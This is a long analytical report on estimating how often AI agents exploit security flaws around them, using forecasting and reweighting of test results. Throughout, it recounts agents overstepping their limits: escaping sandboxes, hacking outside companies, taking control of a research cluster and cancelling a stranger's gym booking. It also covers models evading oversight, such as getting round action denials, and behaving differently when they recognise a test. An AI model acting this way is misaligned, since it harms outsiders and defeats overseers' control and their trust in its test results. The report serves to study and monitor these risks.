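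Finally, agents and attackers have different reasons to act. A criminal can search the whole internet for systems worth robbing, while an agent encounters only the flaws around it. The main known trigger for an agent to exploit one is a blocked task, as in OpenAI's July incident, and EPSS has no input corresponding to that.

One input, the presence of public exploit code, probably matters for both. An agent may have learned such code in training or find it online, which would raise its success rate. For known flaws, an EPSS score could therefore be used in a forecast about agents, if data showed that it improved the forecast.

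### What an equivalent for agents would need

An equivalent model would estimate the chance that a particular run includes an attempt, using only what the operator knows before the run starts.

| Part | EPSS | Equivalent for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One published flaw over 30 days | One run in one environment |
| Label | An attempt by anyone that a sensor detects | An agent-initiated attempt that a reviewer confirms |
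| Inputs | Vendor, age, exploit code, online mentions and others | Model, task difficulty, permissions, stated scope, known weaknesses |
| Data | Sensors at many organizations | Logs of all runs, including uneventful ones |
| Test | Later months | Later months, in environments not used for training |

Operators could measure most of the inputs easily. They could estimate a task's difficulty from the share of earlier runs that completed it, and find the agent's permissions in its configuration. The instructions contain the stated scope, meaning what the agent may and may not do. A firm prohibition stopped Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's experiments, so scope probably matters a great deal.

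A first version could be as simple as the original EPSS, a logistic regression in which each input multiplies the odds of an attempt. Suppose the odds in an ordinary run are 1 in 100,000, a blocked task multiplies them by 50, and an explicit prohibition divides them by 10. A run with both then has odds of about 1 in 20,000. These numbers are illustrative, and real ones would have to come from data.

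The labels would be harder to get than the inputs. Reviewers would have to record enough detail about each attempt to support both a strict and a broad count. Incident databases could add some positive cases, but not the uneventful runs needed for comparison.

Agent logs also share the problem that led EPSS's developers to leave out past exploitation, since a run without an alert may still contain an attempt. If the model's developers label every run without an alert as harmless, its probabilities will be too low. If the monitor catches more attempts in coding than in office work, the model will also wrongly rate coding as riskier. To correct for this, people would have to review a random sample of runs in full, including runs with no alert.

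Positive cases are also scarce for agents. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* (2025) mentions evidence of about 12,000 exploited flaws every month. In the worked example for agents, a billion runs contain only 2,000 attempts, most of which go unnoticed. Developers could avoid processing all billion runs by keeping every known attempt and a random 1 in 10,000 of the other runs, then counting each sampled run 10,000 times.

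A burst of related runs provides less evidence than the same number of independent runs. If developers split the roughly 700 runs of the Hugging Face attack at random between training and testing, a model could look accurate merely because it had learned details of that incident. All runs from one incident should therefore go into either the training set or the test set.

A prediction model for agents would also go out of date faster. The accuracy of EPSS v3 declined only slightly over two years, but AI developers often replace their models within months, and a new AI model can behave very differently from the last. The operator would therefore need to test the forecasts again after each release.

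Some components already exist. Wang and colleagues' rebuilt incidents, most of which have versions with and without the hazard, could supply early training data on how a hazard changes behavior. Jones and colleagues' method for forecasting rare outputs could also help, but it uses the model's answers rather than its permissions or instructions, so it doesn't show an operator which permissions or instructions to change.

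### Testing the probabilities

A common test of probability forecasts is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ(forecastᵢ − outcomeᵢ)²

The outcome is 1 if the run included an attempt and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. Suppose an operator reviews 1,000 runs in full. Of these, 100 had a blocked task, and the agent made an attempt in 10 of them. There were no attempts in the other 900. Four possible forecasts would score as follows:

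| Forecast | Ordinary runs | Runs with a blocked task | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attempts ever | 0% | 0% | 0.0100 |
| Same risk everywhere | 1% | 1% | 0.0099 |
| Accurate for each group | 0% | 10% | 0.0090 |
| Exaggerated for blocked tasks | 0% | 40% | 0.0180 |

The last two forecasts rank the runs identically, so they would get the same result on the kind of accuracy score that Empirical Security publishes. Their Brier scores would differ, because the Brier score penalizes the exaggerated probabilities.

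It is less helpful when events are very rare. Even in this example, a forecast of no attempts scores only slightly worse than the accurate forecast. A better baseline is the forecast that assumes the same risk everywhere. The accurate forecast's score is about 9% lower than that baseline's, while the exaggerated forecast's score is about 82% higher.

Operators should also check calibration directly, by grouping runs with similar forecasts and comparing the expected number of attempts with the actual number. This takes a lot of data. If the forecast is 10% and 100 runs produce 10 attempts, the exact 95% confidence interval for the true rate still runs from 4.9% to 17.6%. If the forecast is one in 5 million, an operator would have to review 50 million runs in full to expect 10 attempts. Direct calibration tests are therefore practical mainly for high-risk groups, such as runs with a blocked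 task and a reachable flaw.

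## Carrying test results over to ordinary use

Most published rates of agent misbehavior come from tests, which are designed to create conditions that are rare in deployment. Every agent in a test may face an impossible task and a weak sandbox, while a customer's agent may meet that combination once in thousands of runs or less. Estimating a deployment rate from a test rate therefore also requires an estimate of how common the test's conditions are in ordinary use.

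### Reweighting a test result

The standard correction is to sort deployed runs into conditions and weight the rate in each by how common it is:

deployment rate = Σ (share of deployed runs in condition c × rate in condition c)

Pollsters do the same when their sample contains too many people of one age. The earlier equation, p = f × b × a × s, is a special case in which only one condition produces events. That condition accounts for a share f × b of runs and produces events at a rate of a × s.

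In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, Claude Opus 5 took a severely harmful action in 31% of runs. If 1 in 100,000 deployed runs is a hacking task with no permitted solution, such runs add 0.31 × 0.00001, or about 3 harmful runs per million. The share of 1 in 100,000 is only an assumption. The table shows how the result, in harmful runs per million, depends on that share and on the sampling error in the 31%:

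| Share of deployed runs | Rate of 24% | Rate of 31% | Rate of 39% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 240 | 310 | 390 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.024 | 0.031 | 0.039 |

Sampling error changes the result by a factor of 1.6, while the unknown share changes it by a factor of 10,000. Repeating the test a thousand times would reduce only the sampling error.

Untested conditions can matter even more. In the following example, the rates for the first two conditions come from Anthropic's simulations of Opus 5, and everything else is illustrative. The two simulations count different things, so the total is a rough count of misbehavior, not of exploitation alone.

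| Condition | Share of runs | Rate | Runs per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking task with no permitted solution | 1 in 100,000 | 31% | 3.1 |
| Coding task that the agent can't complete inside its sandbox | 1 in 1,000 | 15% | 150 |
| All other runs | Nearly all | 1 in a million | 1 |

The coding tasks make up most of the total because they are a hundred times as common, although their rate is half as high. The last row is also a problem because there are so many ordinary runs. A test of 1,000 ordinary runs with no events would still be consistent with a rate of up to 3,000 per million, about a thousand times what the hacking tasks contribute.

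An operator can measure the shares from its own logs, but rare conditions are easy to overcount. If a million runs included 10 blocked hacking tasks, an AI classifier that found all 10 but wrongly flagged 0.1% of the other runs would flag about 1,010 in total. The uncorrected share would be about 100 times too high, so people would have to check a sample of the flagged runs to correct the estimate.

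The formula also assumes that agents behave the same way in testing and deployment under the same condition. "Blocked hacking task" may be too broad a condition for this assumption to hold, because small details can completely change an agent's behavior.

### How much one detail can matter

The clearest example is the experiment described earlier, in which Anthropic restarted Claude Opus 4.7 with different information about a real company it had found. Anthropic also separated samples in which the model only read pages or data from those in which it changed something, scanned the system or tried to get past a login:

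| Information added | Only read (%) | Changed, scanned or tried to get past a login (%) | Any action (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 21 | 69 |
| A record showing that the company was real | 50 | 17 | 67 |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 21 | 2 | 23 |
| A firm prohibition from the operator | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Evidence that the target was real made almost no difference, because the model already took it to be real. When Anthropic asked whether the company was real, the model answered yes 89% of the time. It also said 75% of the time that it was authorized to access the system, but when asked who had given permission, it said that it was not authorized. When not asked, it raised ownership or authorization in only 1.5% of replays.

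The notice cut the more serious actions about tenfold but cut reading by only about half. Each condition had roughly 48 samples, so the 2% represents a single sample, and the size of the larger effect is uncertain. Still, such notices should count for more when estimating serious break-ins than when estimating unauthorized access of any kind.

In deployment, the average depends on how often operators and outside systems state what is forbidden. If an agent in this position had a firm prohibition 50% of the time, a notice 40% of the time and neither 10% of the time, the average rate of any action would be 16%. With the same model and the same flaw, but a prohibition 10% of the time and neither signal 50% of the time, the average would be 44%.

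Even the 0% may not last through a long run. In a related experiment, Anthropic reminded Claude Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped at once in 90% of samples when it had just read the reminder, but in only 40% when it had taken three turns since. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 incident. An operator who states a prohibition only once, at the start of a ten-hour run, therefore can't count on it working as well later in the run as a fresh one would.

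### Features of tests that bias the rate

The tests probably overstate the rates for ordinary use, even within the right condition, for several reasons. Few users press an agent to misbehave as Anthropic's automated auditor does. The agents in the incidents also often had no good way to stop. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task eight times, but a misconfiguration prevented it. When Anthropic restarted its internal research model with permission to end the task without a penalty, the model gave up in every sample within four turns of finding its target unreachable. A deployed agent can usually stop and go back to its user, though nobody may be available when it runs unattended overnight.

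The tests also left out safeguards. For three of its incidents, Anthropic checked which actions would have been denied by Claude Code's auto mode, which reviews an agent's actions before they run. Auto mode would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's, perhaps because that run looked like an ordinary hacking exercise. Mythos 5 often tried to get around a denial, though only in simple ways.

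Anthropic's filters against cyberattacks would have stopped all three runs, but they triggered almost immediately, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise. An agent that finds a password with too much access while filing expenses has no such instructions. When Anthropic scored only the model's actions, the filters still flagged more than 40% of turns in each incident, but those actions were overt attacks. A single reduction factor for safeguards, taken from hacking tests, would probably overstate how well they work in office tasks.

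Short tests have the opposite bias: they understate the risk of long runs. If an agent has a 1% chance of crossing a boundary in each hour of work, a one-hour test has a 1% chance of including a crossing, while a 20-hour run has an 18% chance of including at least one. The hourly chance may also rise during a run. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long runs. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, and Opus 4.7 took more than 1,800 actions before it found the real company, so a test that stopped after 1,000 actions would have recorded no crossing.

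### Models that recognize a test

A model that knows it is in a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, had already affected the results of some alignment tests by March 2026, according to OpenAI. If q is the share of test runs in which the model recognizes the test, then

observed rate = q × (rate when it recognizes the test) + (1 − q) × (rate when it does not)

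A test with no events in 100 runs normally supports an upper bound of about 3% on the event rate. But if the model recognized 90 of the runs as tests and behaved well for that reason, only the other 10 are evidence about deployment, and the upper bound rises to 26%.

It is hard to measure q. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use. It labeled at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. But a model that can recognize a test when asked may not think about it unprompted. The model explicitly reasoned that it was in a test in 26.8% of runs in a set of scheming tests, and in 1.2% of runs in a set of reward-hacking tests. Because a model can also recognize a test without writing it down, the true q lies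 somewhere between the unprompted and prompted figures.

Test results are harder to carry over to ordinary use with newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing that it was in a test. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, which are one of the main ways to measure q. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target in 48% of runs of a test based on the Hugging Face incident, while GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, did so in none. Either better alignment or better recognition of the test could explain the whole drop, and the two would lead to very different behavior in deployment.

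Recognizing a simulation can also make a model behave worse. The models that caused severe harm in Anthropic's hacking exercise correctly believed the setting was fake, so part of Opus 5's 31% rate may reflect a sensible judgment that nobody could get hurt. If a deployed agent in the same position believed its surroundings were fake only a tenth as often, the rate might fall to about 3%, and the estimate might fall from 3 per million to 0.3 per million.

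That adjustment is safe only if models reach the conclusion for good reasons, and Mythos 5 did not. When separate copies of the model saw the outputs from its incident one at a time, they judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly treated the evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. Anthropic suggests that models may assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure, because so much of their training takes place in simulations. Ordinary work can be ambiguous too, as when a company's test copy of a database looks fake but is sometimes connected to live systems.

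Evaluation awareness can bias test results in either direction. A model will look safer than it is if it expects a grader to punish misconduct, or more dangerous if it thinks its victims are imaginary. Researchers therefore can't correct for it by adding a standard margin to every test result.

### Replaying real traffic

One remedy is to start from real use instead of an invented scenario. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI took users' past conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, had the new model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. Because the conversations are a random sample of real use, common and rare conditions appear in roughly the same proportions as in real use, and evaluators don't have to estimate those proportions separately.

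The replays also largely solved the problem of evaluation awareness. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones.

The researchers tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations and three model releases. For the last release, GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions before looking at the real outcomes. The results were good but uneven:

- Among types of disallowed content whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold, the replays predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts chosen for their difficulty, got 7 right.
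- For GPT-5.4, the replays were no better on average than simply assuming that each rate would stay the same. They did better in 8 of the 11 categories that changed at least 1.5-fold.
- The largest error was 21-fold. The replays predicted 1.7 cases of "calculator hacking" per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2.

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. OpenAI regards this as a form of reward hacking, so the largest error was in one of the categories most relevant to agents. The main cause of the error was a mismatch between the replay software and the real product. If the two had matched perfectly, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

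Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat, because the agent's tools act on files and services that have since changed. Running an unreleased model on the live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another AI model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 coding runs by OpenAI employees. The imitating model could consult the original transcript, a copy of the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only network services. A judge model that had to pick the real run from a pair chose wrong 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. When the imitating model lacked these sources, the judge chose wrong only 11.6% of the time.

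OpenAI has since used the method before a release, replaying more than 54,000 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra. It got about half as many higher-severity flags as with GPT-5.6 Sol. The replay is better evidence about ordinary coding than a hacking exercise is, though it covers only use by OpenAI's own staff.

Realistic tools aren't quite enough to estimate how often agents exploit their own security flaws. A model imitating a sandbox may leave out real weaknesses, such as a forgotten network rule, so replays are better suited to measuring attempts than successes. Replays also start from situations that an older model reached. If that model always stopped at a blocked connection, its transcripts contain few examples of what a more persistent model would encounter an hour later.

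Sample size is the other limit. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a replay of 1 million. The chance that it does is about 10%. At the worked example's rate of one exploit in 5 million runs, a replay of 54,000 tasks would have about a 1% chance of containing an exploit.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

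Estimating the rate of rarer events requires a method that can use runs in which nothing went wrong. The forecasting method of Jones and colleagues does this by giving every query a probability of misbehavior instead of a yes or no. If a model answers the same query 1,000 times and misbehaves twice, the query's "elicitation probability" is 0.2%.

The forecast concerns the riskiest query in a sample. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only 1 in n queries reaches, which is roughly what to expect from the riskiest of n queries. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests that for many distributions

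−ln Q(n) = c × n^(−k)

where c and k are constants. On suitably scaled axes this is a straight line, which is the trend that Jones and colleagues fit to the ten riskiest queries.

To see how it works, imagine that the riskiest of 100 queries has a probability of 0.0045% and the riskiest of 1,000 has 0.09%. The values of −ln Q are then 10 and 7, so each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −ln Q by 0.7. Extending the line gives:

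| Number of queries | −ln Q | Expected probability for the riskiest query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.0045% |
| 1,000 | 7 | 0.09% |
| 10,000 | 4.9 | 0.74% |
| 100,000 | 3.4 | 3.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.4 | 9.1% |

A developer who tested 1,000 queries and saw no misbehavior could therefore predict that a million queries would include one that causes misbehavior about 9% of the time.

The main tests checked whether Claude models from 2024 would reveal how to make dangerous chemicals or biological substances. Across all sample sizes, 72% of the forecasts for the riskiest query were within a factor of ten, below the 86% given earlier for one pair of sample sizes. The average error was about 50-fold, so if that average covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. These were mostly errors about tiny probabilities, and the average absolute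 error was below two percentage points. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell-shaped curve to all the queries.

Jones and colleagues also forecast how many of 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, would lead it to choose a misaligned action, such as seeking power or copying itself to another computer. Their forecasts were off by a factor of about 11 on average, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler method. But the model only had to pick one of two written options, and the researchers caution that its answers might not match what it does in open-ended situations.

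Later work has done more to build alternatives than to check these results. Williams and colleagues cite the method as one possible way to estimate rare risks but did not use it, and no independent test on agents appears to have been published. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues estimate the probability that a single query gets a harmful answer. They alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, collect its harmful answers, and correct for how much less likely the original model is to give them. If the unsafe version gives a harmful answer 10% of the time, and each such answer is a thousand times less likely from the original, the estimated probability is 1 in 10,000. This takes far fewer samples than sampling the original model until it gives a harmful answer.

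Both methods are much harder to apply to agents. Jones and colleagues could usually compute the probability of a particular harmful answer directly from the model. An agent can exploit a flaw in countless ways over hundreds of steps, so the only simple way to find the probability is to repeat the run. In their repeated-sampling experiment, Jones and colleagues generated at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries, or at least a million in total, which is practical for short replies but not for ten-hour runs. The method of Angell and colleagues multiplies in a correction at every step, so a few samples can dominate the estimate over a long run.

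As a compromise, evaluators could restart agents just before a decision, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.7, in many realistic environments. Each restart takes a few turns instead of a whole run. They would still have to multiply the result by the chance of an agent reaching that decision.

The sample's limits, discussed earlier, also apply to the forecast. Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000.

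### Do the 2026 incidents say anything about ordinary use?

Some people doubt that the incidents of 2026 are evidence about deployment at all. Their argument has several premises, some stronger than others.

The agents in the main incidents were told to hack something, while most customers want code, documents or bookings. Anthropic therefore considers the behavior it saw unlikely in ordinary use. An order to attack does seem to make attacks on outsiders more likely, but agents also cross boundaries without one. In Anthropic's sandbox simulation, which used ordinary coding work, six of the eight models tried to escape in more than a quarter of runs.

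At least one case also comes from everyday life. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe an Australian who asked a personal agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent discovered that the booking system did not check who was canceling a reservation, and it tested this by removing the person at the front of the queue. The user had not asked for that and told the agent to undo it, but it could not. This counts at least on the broad reading, and it happened without a hacking assignment, an impossible benchmark or a research model. A single case from press reports shows that such events happen, but it cannot be used to estimate how often.

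A second premise is that released models come with safeguards that the evaluators had switched off. This is a good reason to expect a lower rate, but a weaker reason to expect a negligible one, because auto mode would have denied only 7% of the research model's actions. Luck also limited some of the damage in the tests. AISI found that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on a vigilant person rather than a technical barrier.

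Impossible tasks and misconfigured environments may well be rare outside tests, but a low rate per run can still mean many harmful runs. At the 3.1 per million calculated above, a billion runs would include 3,100 harmful ones. Anyone who relies on this rarity needs a figure for the share of ordinary runs that involve such tasks or environments, and nobody has published one.

The fourth premise is that the models thought they were playing a game. This fits the research model fairly well but fits Opus 4.7 poorly, since it knew the company was real. For Mythos 5, the belief seems to have been partly an excuse, and a model that can adopt one convenient belief in a test may adopt another in ordinary use, such as that a restriction is a mistake.

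Finally, AISI reports no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. This is moderately good evidence that dramatic attacks on well-known organizations are uncommon in deployment, because victims sometimes investigate, but it is close to no evidence about quiet exploitation, which users rarely notice.

Together, the premises are a strong argument against using incident rates as deployment rates. Putting AISI's 8.2% or Anthropic's 31% directly into the equation for ordinary runs would almost certainly give an estimate that is far too high. But the premises don't show that the rate in ordinary use is close to zero, because each one lowers the estimate by an unknown amount.

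Pre-release testing gives another reason for caution, because organizations that know the models better than almost anyone failed to think of the conditions that mattered. Anthropic's audits did not reveal misalignment this severe. Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise with no permitted solution and a mix of signs that it was real and signs that it was simulated. OpenAI's tests missed the failures of its long-running model, and AISI did not expect behavior of this extent or severity.

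Any single condition that the audits missed was plausibly unusual and so has a small share of ordinary use. But the reweighting formula adds up all conditions, and a list written before July 2026 would have left out the shared package service, the mistaken internet connection and the faulty prompt. The estimate therefore needs a row for conditions that nobody has thought of. Testing cannot provide the rate for that row, so it has to come from close monitoring of a random sample of real runs.

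## How new evidence should change an estimate

Any estimate of a rare event's rate needs a starting point, which statisticians call a prior. New evidence then shifts the estimate toward the rates that would make that evidence likely. A prior for how often agents exploit their own security flaws could come from multiplying the factors, from counts in logs, or from forecasts of AI break-ins, some of which have since been checked against events.

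### How earlier forecasts turned out

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI progress, estimates how likely a leading developer's best internal model would be to take control of its own servers if it tried. "Partial subversion" means the AI controls enough computing resources to run unmonitored work, and people either don't notice or can't regain control without shutting the computers down entirely. "Self-exfiltration" means the AI copies itself to storage outside the buildings where its overseers meant it to stay.

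| Date | Partial subversion succeeds | Self-exfiltration succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| December 2026 | 1% | Under 1% |
| April 2027 | 5% | 1% |
| August 2027 | 30% | 4% |
| December 2027 | 80% | 30% |

These figures are estimates of the success rate, s, not of how often a model would try. They are based on a workshop poll of ten people, who thought an AI could take over its servers once it could do hacking work that takes a top five-person team most of a year. Dean then lowered the probabilities to allow for very strong security.

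OpenAI's agents arguably achieved partial subversion in the summer of 2026. They held administrator rights over an internal service for about a week, and in July they gained control of a research cluster. But OpenAI regained control, and it is unclear how much unmonitored work the agents ran. METR excluded the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure from its investigation, so the main account comes from OpenAI.

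If those events count, an outcome that Dean gave a 1% chance for December happened about five months early. Dean did not specify a number of attempts, which makes this weaker evidence against the forecast. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one.

Dean's forecast of hacking skill was also slightly slow. He predicted that AI would reach tasks requiring 25 hours of expert work, or five hours from a five-person team, in December 2026. By July, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), leading models could consistently take over a simulated company network, which would take human experts several working days. Epoch AI argues that benchmarks had made this capability foreseeable, but treats the models' choice to attack as a separate matter. METR had warned about motive in May, according to 80,000 Hours'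 *Landmark new METR report*. It concluded that models at four AI companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start "minimal rogue deployments", but this was a qualitative judgment that didn't include a rate.

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) describes a pilot survey about human attackers rather than deployed agents. GovAI ran it with the Forecasting Research Institute, with 17 to 21 respondents per round. In one question, respondents estimated when AI would enable a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop, in three months of full-time work, the kind of powerful exploit behind the most damaging worms of 2017. The median answer was 2031 among cybersecurity experts and 2029 among forecasters with strong records. After Claude Mythos arrived, Halstead and Righetti wrote that both dates "now appear conservative", although they did not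 think AI had reached the threshold yet.

One risk model for computer worms multiplies capability, willingness and damage. Willingness plays the same role for people as the attempt rate does for agents. Individual hackers regularly released worms between 1998 and 2005, so the main obstacle for people today is probably skill. There is no comparable record of what agents do when they have the skill. Survey respondents roughly agreed on the total risk but disagreed widely about some components, such as how willing states are to launch worms. Agreement on a total can hide errors that cancel out, which is a reason to forecast each factor separately.

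Some Metaculus questions are more directly about agents. In December 2024, the 29 forecasters on *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* (2024) gave a 5% chance that this would happen before 2025, and it did not. The 14 forecasters on *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025) had a median date of July 2028 for access outside an AI's designated environment, and gave a 25% chance of this happening before the end of January 2027. On the plain meaning of the question, OpenAI's agents did this about two years before the median date. On *Will it be confirmed before 2027*, which is still open, 14 forecasters give a 7% chance of confirmation that the agents in the July attack took any of OpenAI's model weights, the files that make up a model.

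None of these forecasts gives a value for p, because they estimate the chance that something ever happens, which also depends on the number of runs. The record supports a wide prior with a success rate that leans high, because the forecasters who were wrong mostly expected capability to advance more slowly than it did.

### Updating a rate

Suppose an operator's prior estimate of p is one event per million runs, five times the rate in the earlier worked example. A gamma distribution can express both this estimate and the uncertainty around it. Its parameter α acts like the number of events already seen, and β acts like the number of runs already watched, so its mean is α/β.

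A prior with α = 0.5 and β = 500,000 runs has a mean of one per million and a 95% range of about 0.001 to 5 per million. It carries little weight, equivalent to half an event in 500,000 fully observed runs.

If events are rare and independent, the number that a monitor catches follows a Poisson distribution with mean p × r × N, where r is recall and N is the number of runs. The chance of exactly x confirmed events is proportional to p^x × e^(−prN). The gamma prior is proportional to p^(α−1) × e^(−βp). Multiplying them gives

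p^(α+x−1) × e^(−(β+rN)p)

which is another gamma distribution. The update therefore only requires adding the events to α and the effectively observed runs to β:

updated mean = (α + x) / (β + r × N)

If the operator's monitor covers 10 million runs with 50% recall, that is equivalent to fully observing 5 million runs. If the monitor detects no events, the estimate falls to 0.5 / 5.5 million, or about 0.09 per million. If it detects one, the estimate is 1.5 / 5.5 million, or about 0.27 per million. The table compares these estimates with those the operator should have reached if recall was really 5%. All figures are events per million runs, with the upper end of the 95% range in parentheses.

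| Confirmed events | Recall of 50% | Recall of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 (0.46) | 0.5 (2.5) |
| 1 | 0.27 (0.85) | 1.5 (4.7) |
| 5 | 1.0 (2.0) | 5.5 (11) |

A mistake about recall can reverse the direction of the update. If recall is 50%, the operator would expect five confirmed events under the prior, so finding only one lowers the estimate. If recall is 5%, the expected number is half an event, so finding one raises the estimate. At 10% recall, the expected number is one, so finding one leaves the estimate at one per million.

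An operator who can't tell whether recall is 50% or 5% should weight each column by how likely its recall value is given the log, rather than average the two equally. If both values seemed equally likely beforehand, a log with no events raises the probability of 5% recall to about 70%, because a poor monitor is more likely to produce an empty log. The combined estimate is then about 0.38 per million, four times the estimate for 50% recall.

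The strength of the prior also affects how far new evidence moves the estimate. An operator who starts with α = 5 and β = 5 million has the same mean but ten times as much confidence in it. Ten million clean runs at 50% recall would only halve that operator's estimate, instead of cutting it to one-eleventh. A published prior should therefore include both parameters, or a range, and not just the mean.

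Two adjustments keep the formula from overstating what the operator knows. The operator should count a burst of runs with a single cause as one event, and should give the old model's clean record less weight when a new model replaces it. If the old model's runs are counted at 20% of their original weight, the estimate rises from 0.09 to 0.33 per million before the new model's first run.

### Which evidence would move it most

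The table ranks possible evidence by how far it could move an estimate for public deployment. The sizes of these shifts are illustrative, and the text below shows how to derive them.

| Evidence | What it informs | Direction | Possible size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan of customers' runs with measured recall | p as a whole | Either | 100-fold down, 20-fold up or more |
| Counts of reachable flaws and blocked tasks | f and b | Either | Tenfold or more |
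| Attempt rates of successor models | a | Either | Tenfold up, about twofold down |
| First confirmed case in ordinary use with safeguards on | p as a whole | Up | Two- to threefold |
| Reports by embedded evaluators | Mostly recall and a | Either | Fivefold for internal use, little for customers |
| Another incident in a hacking test | a × s in such tests | Up | A few percent |

A scan of customers' runs ranks first because it needs no assumptions about the separate factors. If a developer scanned 100 million runs with 50% recall and found nothing, the prior of one per million would fall about 100-fold, to 0.01 per million. If the scan found 1,000 separate events, the estimate would rise 20-fold, to 20 per million. Measuring recall precisely enough is feasible. A monitor that caught 40 of 80 planted cases would have a recall of 50%, with an exact 95% interval of 39% to 61%. That uncertainty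 would change the estimate by less than a factor of 1.3 either way. Making the planted cases realistic is harder.

Recall also depends on whether the scan includes the runs that contain incidents. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic's first scan missed the fourth incident because the company wanted to disclose quickly and relied on an AI agent to find the transcripts. Planting cases only in the transcripts that the agent found would not have revealed this gap.

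Runs that combine a reachable flaw with a blocked task are much easier to count than exploitation, because they should be far more common. The worked example put them at 200 per million runs (f × b = 0.01 × 0.02), so a random sample of 10,000 runs would contain about two. If reviewers found 20, the estimate of p would rise tenfold, and the exact interval for the share of runs with the combination would be only 12 to 31 per 10,000. Finding none would be less informative, because the rule of three would put the share below 300 per million, which is still above the assumed value. To show that the combination is rarer than assumed, reviewers would need more than 15,000 runs without a case.

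A successor model can behave differently enough from its predecessor to change the estimate sharply. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* notes that OpenAI's earlier models gave up when they met the same sandbox obstacle as their successor. If an old model tries to get past such an obstacle in 1% of runs and its successor tries in 10%, p rises tenfold, unless the successor misbehaved only because it thought it was in a simulation.

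A lower attempt rate in tests is harder to interpret than a higher one. Newer models behaved better than Claude Mythos 5 in tests, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains this. Suppose a model's measured attempt rate falls tenfold, the two explanations are equally likely, and only better training would lower the rate in deployment. The expected deployment rate is then 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1, or 55% of the old one, so a tenfold fall in the test justifies less than a twofold cut in the estimate. *Concrete Evaluations to Investigate the OpenAI Model That Hacked Hugging Face* proposes telling the model that OpenAI's researchers will be watching closely and checking whether it attacks less often, which could help tell the explanations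 apart. If it does attack less often, the rate without that message is the better guide to how it behaves unattended.

A confirmed case in ordinary use would show that exploitation still happens with the normal safeguards on. The social media posts and the gym-booking case already suggest that it happens in ordinary use, but confirming a case would require the full transcript, the safeguard settings and the user's instructions. If the case were the first event in a monitored set of runs, then with α = 0.5 it would triple the estimate whatever the number of runs or the recall, because the numerator of the formula would go from 0.5 to 1.5.

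A press report of a case, without a count of runs, requires a different calculation. Suppose an operator thinks the rate is equally likely to be 1 or 0.01 per million runs, an average of about 0.5. If there are a billion runs and each event has a 1% chance of becoming known, at least one known case is almost certain at the higher rate but has only about a 10% chance at the lower one. Hearing of a case therefore raises the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 91%, and the average to about 0.9 per million. A second report would raise both much less.

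### Reports by embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators are outside researchers who work within an AI company and see its unpublished material. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that they are needed because tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

Independent evaluators' access varies. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company began giving a METR team employee-like access in October.

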